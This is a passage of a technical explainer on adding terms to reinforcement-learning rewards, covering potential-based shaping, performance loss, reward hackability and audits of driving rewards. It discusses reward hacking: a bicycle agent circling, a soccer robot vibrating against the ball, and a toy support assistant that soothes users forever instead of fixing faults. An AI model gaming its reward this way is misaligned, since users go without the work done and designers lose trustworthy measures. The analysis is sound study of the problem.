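# Adding Terms to a Training Reward: When Behaviour Is Preserved and What the Change Can Cost

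## What does it mean to add a term to a training reward?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system, called the agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and the agent receives a number that scores the step. Training adjusts the agent to make the total of these numbers as large as possible. The agent's designer writes the scoring rule and often adds extra terms to it, such as a bonus for partial progress, a penalty for long answers, or a reward for keeping a user comfortable. The agent then trains on a score that may differ from the one the designer cares about.

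Adding a term to a training reward is usually called reward shaping. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, traces the idea back through robot training in the 1990s to operant conditioning, which means changing an animal's behaviour through reward and punishment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the standard answer to which changes to a reward leave the best behaviour unchanged.

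### States, actions and returns

At each step the agent is in some state, which includes everything about the situation that affects what happens next. The agent picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and gives a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a more general model, in which the agent gets only partial observations and must keep an internal state of its own, and then simplifies it by assuming that the observation fully reveals the environment's state. The simplified model is called a Markov decision process, and most of the theory of added reward terms assumes it.

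For a robot arm that has to pick up a block and put it in a box, the state is the position of the arm and the block, the actions are motor commands, and the reward is 1 when the block lands in the box and 0 at every other step. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models fit the same scheme. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the model itself. The reward usually arrives once, when the response ends.

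Rewards come one step at a time, and the agent needs some way of trading a reward now against a reward later. The return does this by adding them up, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R_t$$

Here $R_t$ is the reward for the action at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. If the task ends, the sum ends with it, and one run from start to finish is called an episode. If the task never ends, γ has to be below 1, or the sum could grow without limit. Yang and colleagues report that language-model training almost always sets γ = 1, which works because every response ends.

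Two runs of the same policy can give different returns because the environment, and often the policy too, is random. The value function, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected (average) return from state s onward under policy π. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible value from every state. Several policies may be optimal, since two ways of doing a job can score exactly the same, and these ties matter when a term is added to the reward.

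### The training reward and the performance loss

Call the reward that measures the job itself the task reward, R. The designer adds an auxiliary term, F, which is also a number that depends on the state, the action and the state that follows. A weight, λ, multiplies F before it goes in, so the agent trains on

$$R_{\text{train}} = R + \lambda F$$

Adding a term to the reward does not change the states, the actions or their consequences. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) treats the sum of the original reward and the added term as the reward of a new decision problem, and a policy that is optimal in the new problem may be suboptimal in the original one.

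Many papers leave λ out and fold it into F. Keeping it separate is useful because designers adjust it directly, but its value means little on its own, since what matters is how large λF is relative to R. A bonus of 0.1 with a weight of 10 is equivalent to a bonus of 1 with a weight of 1. Doubling both R and λF doubles every policy's return and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged.

In Bahrpeyma's account of shaping, the agent learns from the sum of R and the added term, but the designer evaluates it on R alone. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) makes the same distinction, using one symbol for the true reward and another for the designed one. In that paper, the learner's aim is to find the policy with the highest value under the true reward.

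This gives a way to measure harm. Write $J_R(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy from the start of the task, counting task reward only. Let π* be an optimal policy for R, and let $\pi_\lambda$ be the policy that comes out of training on R + λF. The performance loss is

$$L(\lambda) = J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\pi_\lambda)$$

The loss is never negative, because no policy earns more task reward than π*. The auxiliary reward F affects the loss only through its influence on $\pi_\lambda$, so collecting more auxiliary reward does not by itself reduce the loss.

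This definition compares the trained policy with the best possible policy, which may not be the one the agent would have learned without the added term. On a hard task, the agent might learn nothing without that term, so a term with a real performance loss could still leave the designer better off. A loss can arise because the added term moved the optimum or because training stopped short of it. Theoretical results often set aside the second cause by assuming that $\pi_\lambda$ is exactly optimal for the training reward. If several policies are optimal for that reward, the loss can depend on which one training finds.

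### Why designers add terms

The oldest reason to add a term is that task rewards are often too rare to learn from. The robot arm gets its reward of 1 only after it has reached for, grasped, lifted and placed the block. An untrained agent acts more or less at random, and if success takes 20 correct choices in a row, each with a 50% chance of being right, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. Until then every attempt scores zero, so the scores don't show which choices were better. Yang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in language models that reason step by step, where the chance of stumbling on a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. Bahrpeyma identifies two other problems, rewards that arrive long after the action that earned them and rewards that score a whole attempt without indicating which steps were good. An auxiliary term can provide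 feedback along the way, such as a small reward whenever the hand moves closer to the block.

A designer who adds a term F for this reason values what it rewards only as a means to the original goal. The hand's closeness to the block, for example, matters only because it helps the agent get the block into the box. The agent should end up with the policy it would have learned from R alone, given unlimited time, but learn it sooner. Keeping the final behaviour the same requires policy invariance, which means that adding the term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Ng and colleagues found a family of terms that meets this requirement, built from the change in a number assigned to each state. But policy invariance ensures only that the term does not harm the optimum. Bahrpeyma separates the question of whether a solution to the new problem still solves the old one from the question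 of whether the new problem is easier to learn, and notes that theory has established answers to the first but offers much less on the second.

Designers add other terms because they want more of what those terms measure. A robot might earn extra reward when the person working beside it trusts it. Yang and colleagues list auxiliary rewards that encourage language models to keep to a format, match a style, and write grammatical, readable text. These terms are meant to change behaviour, so a readability reward fails if the model writes exactly as it would have without it.

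A term of this kind gives the problem more than one objective. Multi-objective reinforcement learning treats such problems explicitly, and *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues) describes the reward in this setting as a list of numbers, one per objective. Adding λF to R combines these into a single number, and λ sets how much of R the agent can give up for each unit of F it gains. The designer may accept some loss of performance in return for trust or readability, but needs to know how large the loss is and be able to limit it.

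Penalties make F negative wherever the agent does something the designer wants less of. *Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, whose test case was a simulated two-legged walker, already described shaping as a positive or negative increment to the task reward, used to encourage or discourage behaviours. Penalties now commonly target response length. A model rewarded only for correct answers has no incentive to stop writing early. Extra text sometimes helps it correct itself, but also uses more computation and lets errors accumulate. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, a method called DAPO subtracts a penalty that grows with the overrun once a response passes a threshold length. Another, LEASH, adjusts the penalty's weight during training, raising it when responses exceed the target length and lowering it when they fall short. A length penalty is useful only if it changes behaviour, but if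 it is too heavy, the best policy under the training reward may be to give a wrong one-word answer. The designer therefore needs to control the size of the effect, as with a reward for trust.

These purposes can look more alike than they are. Yang and colleagues introduce shaping as a way to speed up learning or bias an agent "without substantially altering the optimal policy", and then give length, format and style as its uses in language models, even though a style reward is meant to alter what the model does. Ties in the task reward partly reconcile the two descriptions. If the task reward R checks only whether the final answer is right, a rambling correct answer and a concise one score the same. When the number of policies is finite, a small enough weight on F affects only the choice between policies that R already ranks equal, so the designer gets shorter answers with no loss in task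 performance. This works only while the designer's extra wish and the task do not conflict. Once the concise answers start to be wrong more often, someone has to decide how many more errors to accept in exchange for brevity.

### Changes that resemble an added reward

Reinforcement learning papers also use the word "auxiliary" in the term "auxiliary loss", which does not change the reward. Most modern agents are neural networks. Their early layers turn raw input into features (an internal representation of the situation), and their later layers turn the features into actions. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, which is unrelated to the performance loss above. An auxiliary loss gives the network an extra training task meant to improve its features.

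The clearest case is the agent that Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) built in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. One of its auxiliary tasks was to look at three recent frames of a game and predict the reward in the next frame. Rewards were rare, so the researchers chose the training examples so that half of them were rewarding. Such a skewed sample would have distorted the agent's estimates of value, but the agent used the predictor only to shape its features, so the researchers could skew the data freely. In a set of three-dimensional mazes, the full agent reached 87% of expert human performance on average, against 54% for the same kind of agent without the auxiliary tasks, and it learned about ten times faster.

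A second auxiliary task in the same agent is closer to an added reward. Jaderberg and colleagues trained extra policies to change the pixels in each patch of the screen as much as possible, and their overall objective adds these pseudo-rewards, weighted by λ, to the task return. Each pseudo-reward belongs to a separate policy, and the policy that plays the game never receives it, so the objective resembles R + λF only in form. The side tasks affect the agent's behaviour only through the features that the policies share, as *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also points out. Auxiliary losses of this sort can also supply a training signal when there is no reward, as *Loss is its own Reward* (2016) argues.

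An auxiliary loss on the features therefore does not change the optimal policy, because the decision problem is the same. It may still affect what the agent learns, since the shared layers have to serve both purposes. However, the label "auxiliary loss" does not reliably show that a term works this way. Many designers reward an agent for making somewhat random choices so that it keeps exploring. Yang and colleagues note that some methods treat this entropy bonus as an auxiliary loss and others make it part of the objective itself. In either form it acts directly on the action probabilities, so it can shift the final policy in a way that predicting the next reward cannot.

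Designers can also change the reward without adding to it. Bahrpeyma's review distinguishes additive shaping, which keeps R in the signal and adds F, from reward replacement, which substitutes something else for R. The review presents this classification as its own, not as standard terminology. The familiar example of replacement is training a language model on the scores of a reward model, which is a second model trained on human judgements of responses. Other methods spread the score for a whole attempt over its individual steps, or score a failed attempt as though the outcome it reached had been the goal. Still others leave the reward unchanged and alter something else, such as the order in which the agent meets its tasks.

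Replacing a reward R with a new reward R′ can be written as adding a term F = R′ − R, but only if there is an R to subtract. When a reward model stands in for human judgement, there is often no separate task reward to compute, so there are no "optimal policies for R" that a proof could show to be preserved. For that reason, Bahrpeyma applies the standard invariance results directly only to additive shaping and requires a separate proof for any other method.

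### A support assistant with two actions

A very small problem shows most of what an added term can do. A support assistant faces a user who is upset about a fault, and it has two actions. "Fix" repairs the fault, earns a task reward of 10 and ends the episode. "Soothe" calms the user, uses up one step and earns no task reward. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

If the assistant fixes the fault at once, its return is 10. If it soothes once before fixing the fault, the 10 arrives one step later and the return is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

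## How does an added term change what the agent learns to do?

Suppose the designer wants a kinder assistant and pays a bonus c for every soothing step. In terms of the training reward R + λF, F is 1 for a soothing step and 0 for a fix, and the weight λ is c. If the assistant soothes n times and then fixes the fault, its training return is

$$c\,(1 + \gamma + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}) + 10\gamma^n = 10c + 10(1-c)\times 0.9^n$$

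The number of soothing steps appears only in $0.9^n$, which shrinks as n grows. When c is below 1, the last term is positive and every soothing step makes it smaller, so the best choice is n = 0. When c is above 1, the last term is negative and every soothing step brings it closer to zero, so the assistant does best by never fixing anything. The return from endless soothing is c/(1 − γ), or 10c.

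| Bonus c | Fix at once | Soothe once, then fix | Soothe for ever | Task return of the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 9.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.9 | 9 | 10 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 10.1 | 11 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 0 |

Raising the bonus c from 0.5 to 0.9 doesn't change the best policy, so a designer might conclude that the bonus is harmless. But at c = 1 all the policies tie, and at c = 1.01 endless soothing earns 10.1, which is 1% more than fixing the fault. The agent then gets none of the task return of 10. No bonus makes "soothe once, then fix" the single best policy, though the designer may have wanted that.

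The threshold, 10(1 − γ), also depends on the discount factor γ. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers it from 1 to 0.1, because the assistant gives more weight to the soothing it could do later.

Larger problems behave similarly. For any one policy, the training return is a straight line in λ, with the policy's task return as its intercept and its auxiliary return as its slope. With finitely many states and actions, there are finitely many deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state), and one of them is always optimal. The policy with the highest line at a given λ is the best one there. It stays the best over a range of weights, until another policy's line overtakes it and the optimal behaviour jumps. A problem with many policies can have many small jumps, which may look like a gradual drift, but the jumps are not guaranteed to be small.

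### Bonuses that the agent can collect repeatedly

Endless soothing yields more reward than fixing the problem because the assistant can collect the bonus at every step, while the fix is rewarded only once. Two well-known cases from early robot learning have the same structure.

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) cite that work among their examples of a common loophole, in which an agent moves in circles to collect a reward for progress and never arrives. For example, if the bicycle earns one point for each metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away, a circle 20 metres across brings it 20 metres closer and then takes it 20 metres back. Each lap therefore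 earns about 20 points and ends where it started. Subtracting a point for each metre of retreat would bring the lap's total to zero.

Parr (2024), in the lecture slides *Shaping*, attributes the circling to a different term, a bonus for staying balanced. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, and the agent receives reward for every moment it stays upright, riding in circles can be the optimal policy. The two accounts differ on which bonus caused the circling, but in both the agent gets more reward by circling than by reaching the goal.

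Parr's other example is a soccer robot whose designers rewarded it for scoring and added a reward for reaching the ball. The robot "vibrated" against the ball, touching it continually, and never tried to score. Ng and colleagues trace some of these well-known "bugs" to added terms outside their invariant family.

Parr notes that a designer could try to balance the two rewards but that this is tricky in practice. A rough calculation shows why. If γ = 0.99, a touch bonus of b collected at every step is worth 100b. Suppose a goal is worth 1 and ends the episode. If the robot could score immediately, b would have to stay below 0.01 for scoring to be worth more. If scoring takes 50 steps, the goal is worth only about 0.6 at the start, and the limit on b drops to about 0.006. The limit is even lower for a robot that still misses most of its shots, so a bonus that would be safe for a good player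 can lead a beginner to keep collecting touches instead of learning to score.

### What a larger weight does

The assistant lost task return and gained soothing as the weight rose. This direction holds in general, and the proof takes only a few lines. Write $J_F(\pi)$ for the auxiliary return of a policy, without the weight. Take two weights, $0 \le \lambda_1 < \lambda_2$, and let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be optimal policies for them. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own weight:

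$$J_R(\pi_1) + \lambda_1 J_F(\pi_1) \;\ge\; J_R(\pi_2) + \lambda_1 J_F(\pi_2)$$

$$J_R(\pi_2) + \lambda_2 J_F(\pi_2) \;\ge\; J_R(\pi_1) + \lambda_2 J_F(\pi_1)$$

Adding the two lines cancels the task returns and leaves

$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)\,\big(J_F(\pi_2) - J_F(\pi_1)\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

Since $\lambda_2$ is the larger weight, $J_F(\pi_2)$ is at least $J_F(\pi_1)$, so the auxiliary return cannot fall. The first inequality then gives

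$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \;\ge\; \lambda_1\big(J_F(\pi_2) - J_F(\pi_1)\big) \;\ge\; 0$$

and so the task return cannot rise. Rearranging the second inequality in the same way shows that the task return given up is at most $\lambda_2$ times the auxiliary return gained. Between the two weights, then, the agent trades task return for auxiliary return at a price somewhere between $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. The assistant gives up 10 units of task return for 10 units of soothing, a price of 1, which is exactly where its behaviour switched.

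The proof applies only when both policies are optimal for their training rewards, and real training often doesn't produce optimal policies. If a designer tries several weights and the task return goes up, that is therefore evidence about the training process, not about the optimum.

### Policies that no weight selects

Each policy can be plotted with its auxiliary return on the horizontal axis and its task return on the vertical axis. A policy is on the Pareto front if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on the other. Any policy that is optimal for some positive λ is on this front, because a policy that did better on one objective and no worse on the other would have a higher weighted sum.

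However, a point on the front may not maximise R + λF for any value of λ. Maximising R + λF is equivalent to sliding a straight line of slope −λ up and to the right across the chart until it touches the last point. That last point can be on a part of the front that bulges outwards, but never inside a dent.

For the assistant, soothing once and then fixing gives a task return of 9 and an auxiliary return of 1. Soothing twice before fixing gives 8.1 and 1.9. The two returns always add up to 10, so the front is a straight line between "fix at once" and "soothe for ever". The sliding line touches one end or the other, or the whole front when c = 1, so no bonus singles out a policy in between.

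Suppose the assistant has a third action, "patch", which sends a kind message with a temporary workaround and ends the episode. It earns a task return of 4 and an auxiliary return of 4, and the designer will accept only three policies: fix at once, patch at once, or soothe for ever. The patch is on the front, since each of the others is worse on one objective. But its training return is 4 + 4c, and at every weight c at least one of the alternatives scores higher. At c = 1, for example, the patch scores 8 and both alternatives score 10. If the patch earned 7 on each objective instead, it would be the best policy for every c between about 0.43 and 2.33, so as c increased, the best policy would change from fixing to patching and then to soothing.

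Allowing randomised policies removes the dents in the front. If the assistant tosses a coin at the start to decide whether to fix the fault or soothe for ever, its expected returns are 5 for the task and 5 for soothing, both better than the patch's. Weighted sums therefore miss parts of the front only when the designer rules out randomised policies. The designer can have good reason to rule them out, since under the coin toss half of the users never get their fault fixed. To get the patch, the designer then has to specify the objective differently, such as by maximising soothing subject to a minimum task return.

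### When improving one reward can never lower another

The comparison so far has been between optimal policies, but an agent in training also passes through many policies that are not optimal. A designer who sees the training reward rise would like to know that the task return is not falling. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is certain. It calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise. If one reward ranks two policies equally and the other does not, that difference alone does not make the rewards hackable.

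Two kinds of unhackable pair are easy to find. The rewards may be equivalent, meaning that they put all the policies in the same order, or one of them may be trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Skalse and colleagues proved that on a large enough set of policies there are no others. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, every state reachable, and rewards that depend only on the current step. The policies must be stationary, so that the action probabilities depend only on the current state. The set of policies must also contain an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all the policies that differ from it by small changes in the action probabilities. Then any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on that set are equivalent on it. (The paper's abstract says that one of the two must be constant, which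 leaves out the equivalent pairs.)

The proof relies on a policy's return being linear in its visit counts, the discounted number of times that it takes each action in each state. Each reward's return therefore increases fastest in one fixed direction in the space of visit counts. If the two rewards' directions differ, some small step raises one return and lowers the other, and in an open set that step can always be made small enough to stay inside the set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem as a special case of a result about any two value functions whose gradients point in different directions.

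The training reward R + λF has return $J_R + \lambda J_F$. If R is not trivial, this return ranks all stationary policies as R does only when $J_F$ is constant or changes in fixed proportion to $J_R$ (and, if the proportion is negative, only while λ is small enough). In the original two-action assistant, the change is proportional because the two returns always add up to 10. Its training reward agrees with the task reward on every pair of policies while c is below 1, and reverses every strict preference once c is above 1. Few real auxiliary terms have returns that are constant or proportional in this way. For the rest, any positive weight, however small, makes R and R + λF a hackable pair.

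This is consistent with the threshold below which a bonus leaves the best policy unchanged, because a bonus can reverse the order of two poor policies without affecting the best one. In the example of the assistant with a patch, the best policy at c = 0.1 is still to fix the fault at once. But the patch has a higher task return than a policy that soothes with probability 94% at each step and otherwise fixes the fault (4 against about 3.9), and a lower training return (4.4 against about 4.5). An agent that trains to the optimum is unaffected, but one that stops early may have moved towards a policy that does worse at the task.

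Skalse and colleagues tried to avoid the result by narrowing the set of policies. Restricting it to policies within some margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic ones, does not help, because both sets still contain open sets. Restricting it to a finite set does help. They show that for any reward and any finite set of policies, there is a second, non-trivial reward that is unhackable with the first and not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition that the original proof used but did not state, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.

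Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1. If the training reward adds a bonus λ for cleaning the attic, it values the attic alone at 1 + λ and the other two rooms together at 2. The pair of true and training rewards is therefore safe while λ is below 1 and hackable once λ exceeds 1. As with the concise and rambling answers, a small enough weight is safe when there are finitely many policies. But a modern agent chooses probabilities from a continuous range, so the first theorem applies again.

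The theorem does not predict that training will fail. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking" and that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a reversal even if the effect is tiny or no training run would ever encounter the two policies, so they suggest counting only reversals that lose more than some margin of true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gets a positive result by comparing only two policies, the one optimal for its current reward estimate and a fixed reference policy. Still, the worry has some empirical support. Skalse and colleagues report that Pan and colleagues built stand-in rewards for nine settings and that optimising them led to reward hacking in five. In some published training runs, the true reward rose with the stand-in for a while, then suddenly collapsed as the stand-in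 kept rising.

### Checking the weights before training

A designer can compare a few well-chosen runs using only arithmetic, though not every pair of policies. Knox and colleagues did this for published rewards in autonomous driving, which typically add up terms for speed or progress, collisions, and sometimes smoothness. They reviewed 19 papers and judged that 13 included shaping, such as a bonus for overtaking or a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane. They examined 10 papers closely, often writing to the authors for missing details, and could estimate the returns needed for the comparison in 9.

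The first comparison was between a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and a car that stays parked. Nearly anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine rewards gave the car that crashes a higher return.

The weights show how this can happen. Knox and colleagues report that the reward published with the driving simulator CARLA gives 1 point per metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage, which is measured from 0 to 1. A crash with maximum damage therefore cancels only 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, crashing halfway scores about 500 points, while staying parked scores none. One of the two rewards that passed, from LeTS-Drive, has a smoothness term that subtracts 0.1 points for each step with acceleration, or about 1.8 points over an average successful trip. A collision subtracts at least 500 points, so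 the smoothness term is unlikely to make the agent prefer a crash.

Ranking a crash below staying parked is a low bar, so Knox and colleagues also asked how much risk each reward would accept. They looked for the probability p of a successful trip at which a gamble between success and a crash is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

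In their worked example, the returns are −5 for parking, 10 for success and −10 for a crash. Solving gives p = 0.25, so the reward favours driving even if nearly three trips in four end in a crash. At that threshold, one-kilometre trips would mean a collision every 0.83 kilometres. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards would favour driving with about 2,000 times as many crashes as their rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine came from a racing video game, which they say should not be held to real-world standards. Their estimates also rest on assumptions, such as a one-kilometre route where a paper gave no length, but gaps this large leave plenty of room for errors in them.

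Knox and colleagues accept that heavy collision penalties can teach an agent that still drives badly not to drive at all, but they reject light penalties as the solution. A designer can instead start from a better policy, or begin with a low collision weight and raise it to its true value as the driving improves. Either way, the final reward still reflects how bad a crash is. For all eight papers whose authors described their process, however, the reward had been tuned by trial and error until the agent behaved acceptably. Weights chosen that way may suit only the algorithm and length of training used in the tuning, and a longer run can take the agent past a threshold that the shorter ones never reached.

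Comparing runs before training catches only the failures that someone anticipates, and few people would anticipate a robot vibrating against a ball. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest another comparison if training produces odd behaviour. The designer computes the return of the observed run, then changes the run as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour and computes the return again. If the observed run has the higher return, the reward probably has a loophole, and more training is unlikely to fix the problem.

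## Which added terms leave the best behaviour unchanged?

The bicycle's laps and the robot's touches increased the agent's reward because the added term's total depended on what the agent did. If the total were the same for every policy, the term would not change how policies rank, whatever its weight. Ng and colleagues found a simple way to build terms with this property.

The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually a rough measure of how promising the state is. The added term then rewards the change in potential over a step:

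$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here s′ is the state that follows s, and γ is the task's discount factor. According to the theorem, R + F has the same optimal policies as R for any function Φ, even one that is a poor guide. Ng and colleagues assume that the task has finitely many states, and that either γ is below 1 or every policy is certain to reach an end state after which there is no more reward. Multiplying F by the weight λ also leaves the optimal policies unchanged, because λF is a term of the same kind with potential λΦ.

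### Why every policy gains the same amount

Take a run that visits the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3$. Over its three steps, the discounted total of the added term is

$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big] + \gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)\big]$$

After multiplying out, $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)$. Only $\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$ is left. The same cancellation, known as telescoping, works for a run of any length T:

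$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\Phi(s_t) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the run never ends, and if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, then $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as T grows. The total is then −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. If the run ends, the total is also −Φ(s₀), provided that the last state has a potential of zero.

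Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount in a given state. Write Q(s,a) for the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. With the added term, it becomes

$$Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$$

The shift does not depend on the action, so whichever action had the highest value still has it.

Ng and colleagues reached the same result through the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action under optimal play equal to its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action after it:

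$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma \max_{a'}\big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\big]$$

This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q* − Φ in place of Q*. For a discounted task the equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ must be the optimal value under the new reward.

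The identity for Q′ holds for every policy, including poor ones. A policy whose return is 3 below the optimum under R is also 3 below the optimum under R + F, so near-optimal policies stay near-optimal. The hackability theorem in the previous section did not rule out an auxiliary return that is the same for every policy, and potential-based terms have that property.

A lecture on the paper by Ng and colleagues applies this to a small bicycle problem without discounting. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then total 2 − 1 = 1, so the agent can collect reward forever by going back and forth without reaching the goal. If the positions instead have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still gives 2, but a step back gives −4. The two steps then total −2, the same as under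 the original reward.

With discounting, a cycle can earn some shaping reward from a potential-based term, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by going round one. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and the agent waits in a state with a potential of −10. Each step of waiting earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, so an agent that waits for ever earns a discounted total of 10. An agent that goes straight to an end state with potential zero earns the same 10 in a single step. Bahrpeyma makes this point against the common claim that a cycle earns no shaping reward.

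### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added term is not potential-based, there is some combination of transition probabilities and task reward for which training on the sum can give a suboptimal policy. So a designer who knows nothing about the task can rely only on potential-based terms and on multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. Other terms may still be harmless in some tasks. Ng and colleagues write that other changes may fail "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process).

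The soothing bonus of 0.5 per step is not potential-based, yet it left the assistant's best policy unchanged. If fixing the fault were worth only 4, less than the 5 from endless soothing, the same bonus would make the assistant soothe forever. A designer who knows that the fix is worth 10 can use the bonus safely. The next section covers ways to correct terms of other forms.

### The assistant with a potential for calm

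Suppose the designer gives the upset user a potential of 0, the calm user a potential of p, and the end of the episode a potential of 0. Soothing moves the user from upset to calm and earns 0.9p. Fixing the fault then earns 10 for the task and loses p, because the potential drops from p to 0. This comes one step later, so the total is

$$0.9p + 0.9\,(10 - p) = 9$$

The p terms cancel. With p = 100, the assistant receives 90 for its first kind message and then a net −90 for the repair, so the discounted return is still 9. Soothing for ever returns 0, because the assistant gains 0.9p from the first message and then loses 0.1p at each later step, which cancels the gain after discounting. Fixing at once returns 10, so it stays the best policy for every p.

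The result depends on the zero at the end. If the episode can end with the user calm and the potential still at p, the fix loses only p − 0.9p = 0.1p, and soothing first is worth

$$0.9p + 0.9\,(10 - 0.1p) = 9 + 0.81p$$

This passes 10 once p exceeds about 1.23. The table gives the training returns for p = 2.

| Policy | Final potential set to 0 | Final potential left at its usual value |
|---|---|---|
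| Fix at once | 10 | 10 |
| Soothe once, then fix | 9 | 10.62 |
| Soothe twice, then fix | 8.1 | 9.56 |
| Soothe for ever | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the best policy is to soothe once and then fix. No bonus per soothing step could make this the single best policy. A designer who wants this change could therefore use the final potential, for instance to reward ending with a user's trust, but using it is a mistake if the goal is policy invariance.

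### How an episode has to end

*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) worked out the general condition. The agent cannot influence the second term of the telescoped total $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, but it can influence the first, because its actions affect where and when an episode ends. In the paper's example, one end state gives no task reward and has a potential of 1,000, while another gives a task reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first gives a total of 1000γ and entering the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the state with no task reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

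Setting the final potential to zero works because the last step then takes back whatever potential the agent has gained, or restores what it has lost. Giving no shaping reward on the final step, as Grześ had suggested in earlier work, does not fix the problem. The designer could have given the same unequal potentials to the states just before the two ends, so the agent would collect the difference one step earlier and nothing would take it back.

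Strictly, the leftover term only has to be the same whatever the agent does. If γ = 1, giving all end states the same potential is enough. With discounting, even a single end state can break this condition, because a positive potential there is worth more the sooner the agent arrives.

The condition also applies to episodes that end because time runs out, since any state can then be the last one. Under Grześ's rule, the potential of a state is zero when a run stops there and keeps its usual value when another run passes through it.

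His result also explains what was wrong with the plain soothing bonus. Suppose the upset user and the calm user both have a potential of −10c, and the end has a potential of zero. Each soothing step then earns −9c + 10c = c, the same as the plain bonus, but fixing the fault earns an extra 10c. Every policy therefore gains 10c, and fixing the fault at once remains best. The plain bonus added nothing for fixing the fault, so the assistant lost future bonuses by finishing the job.

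### A potential as a first guess

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that, for some learners, shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table with an estimate of Q(s,a) for every state and action. After each step it moves the estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the reward r just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. Wiewiora compared two such learners. One receives the shaping reward as well as the task reward and starts from a table Q₀. The other receives only the task reward but starts from Q₀ + Φ, which adds each state's potential to the initial estimate for every action in that state.

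If both learners go through the same experiences, they make the same corrections. The first learner's error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

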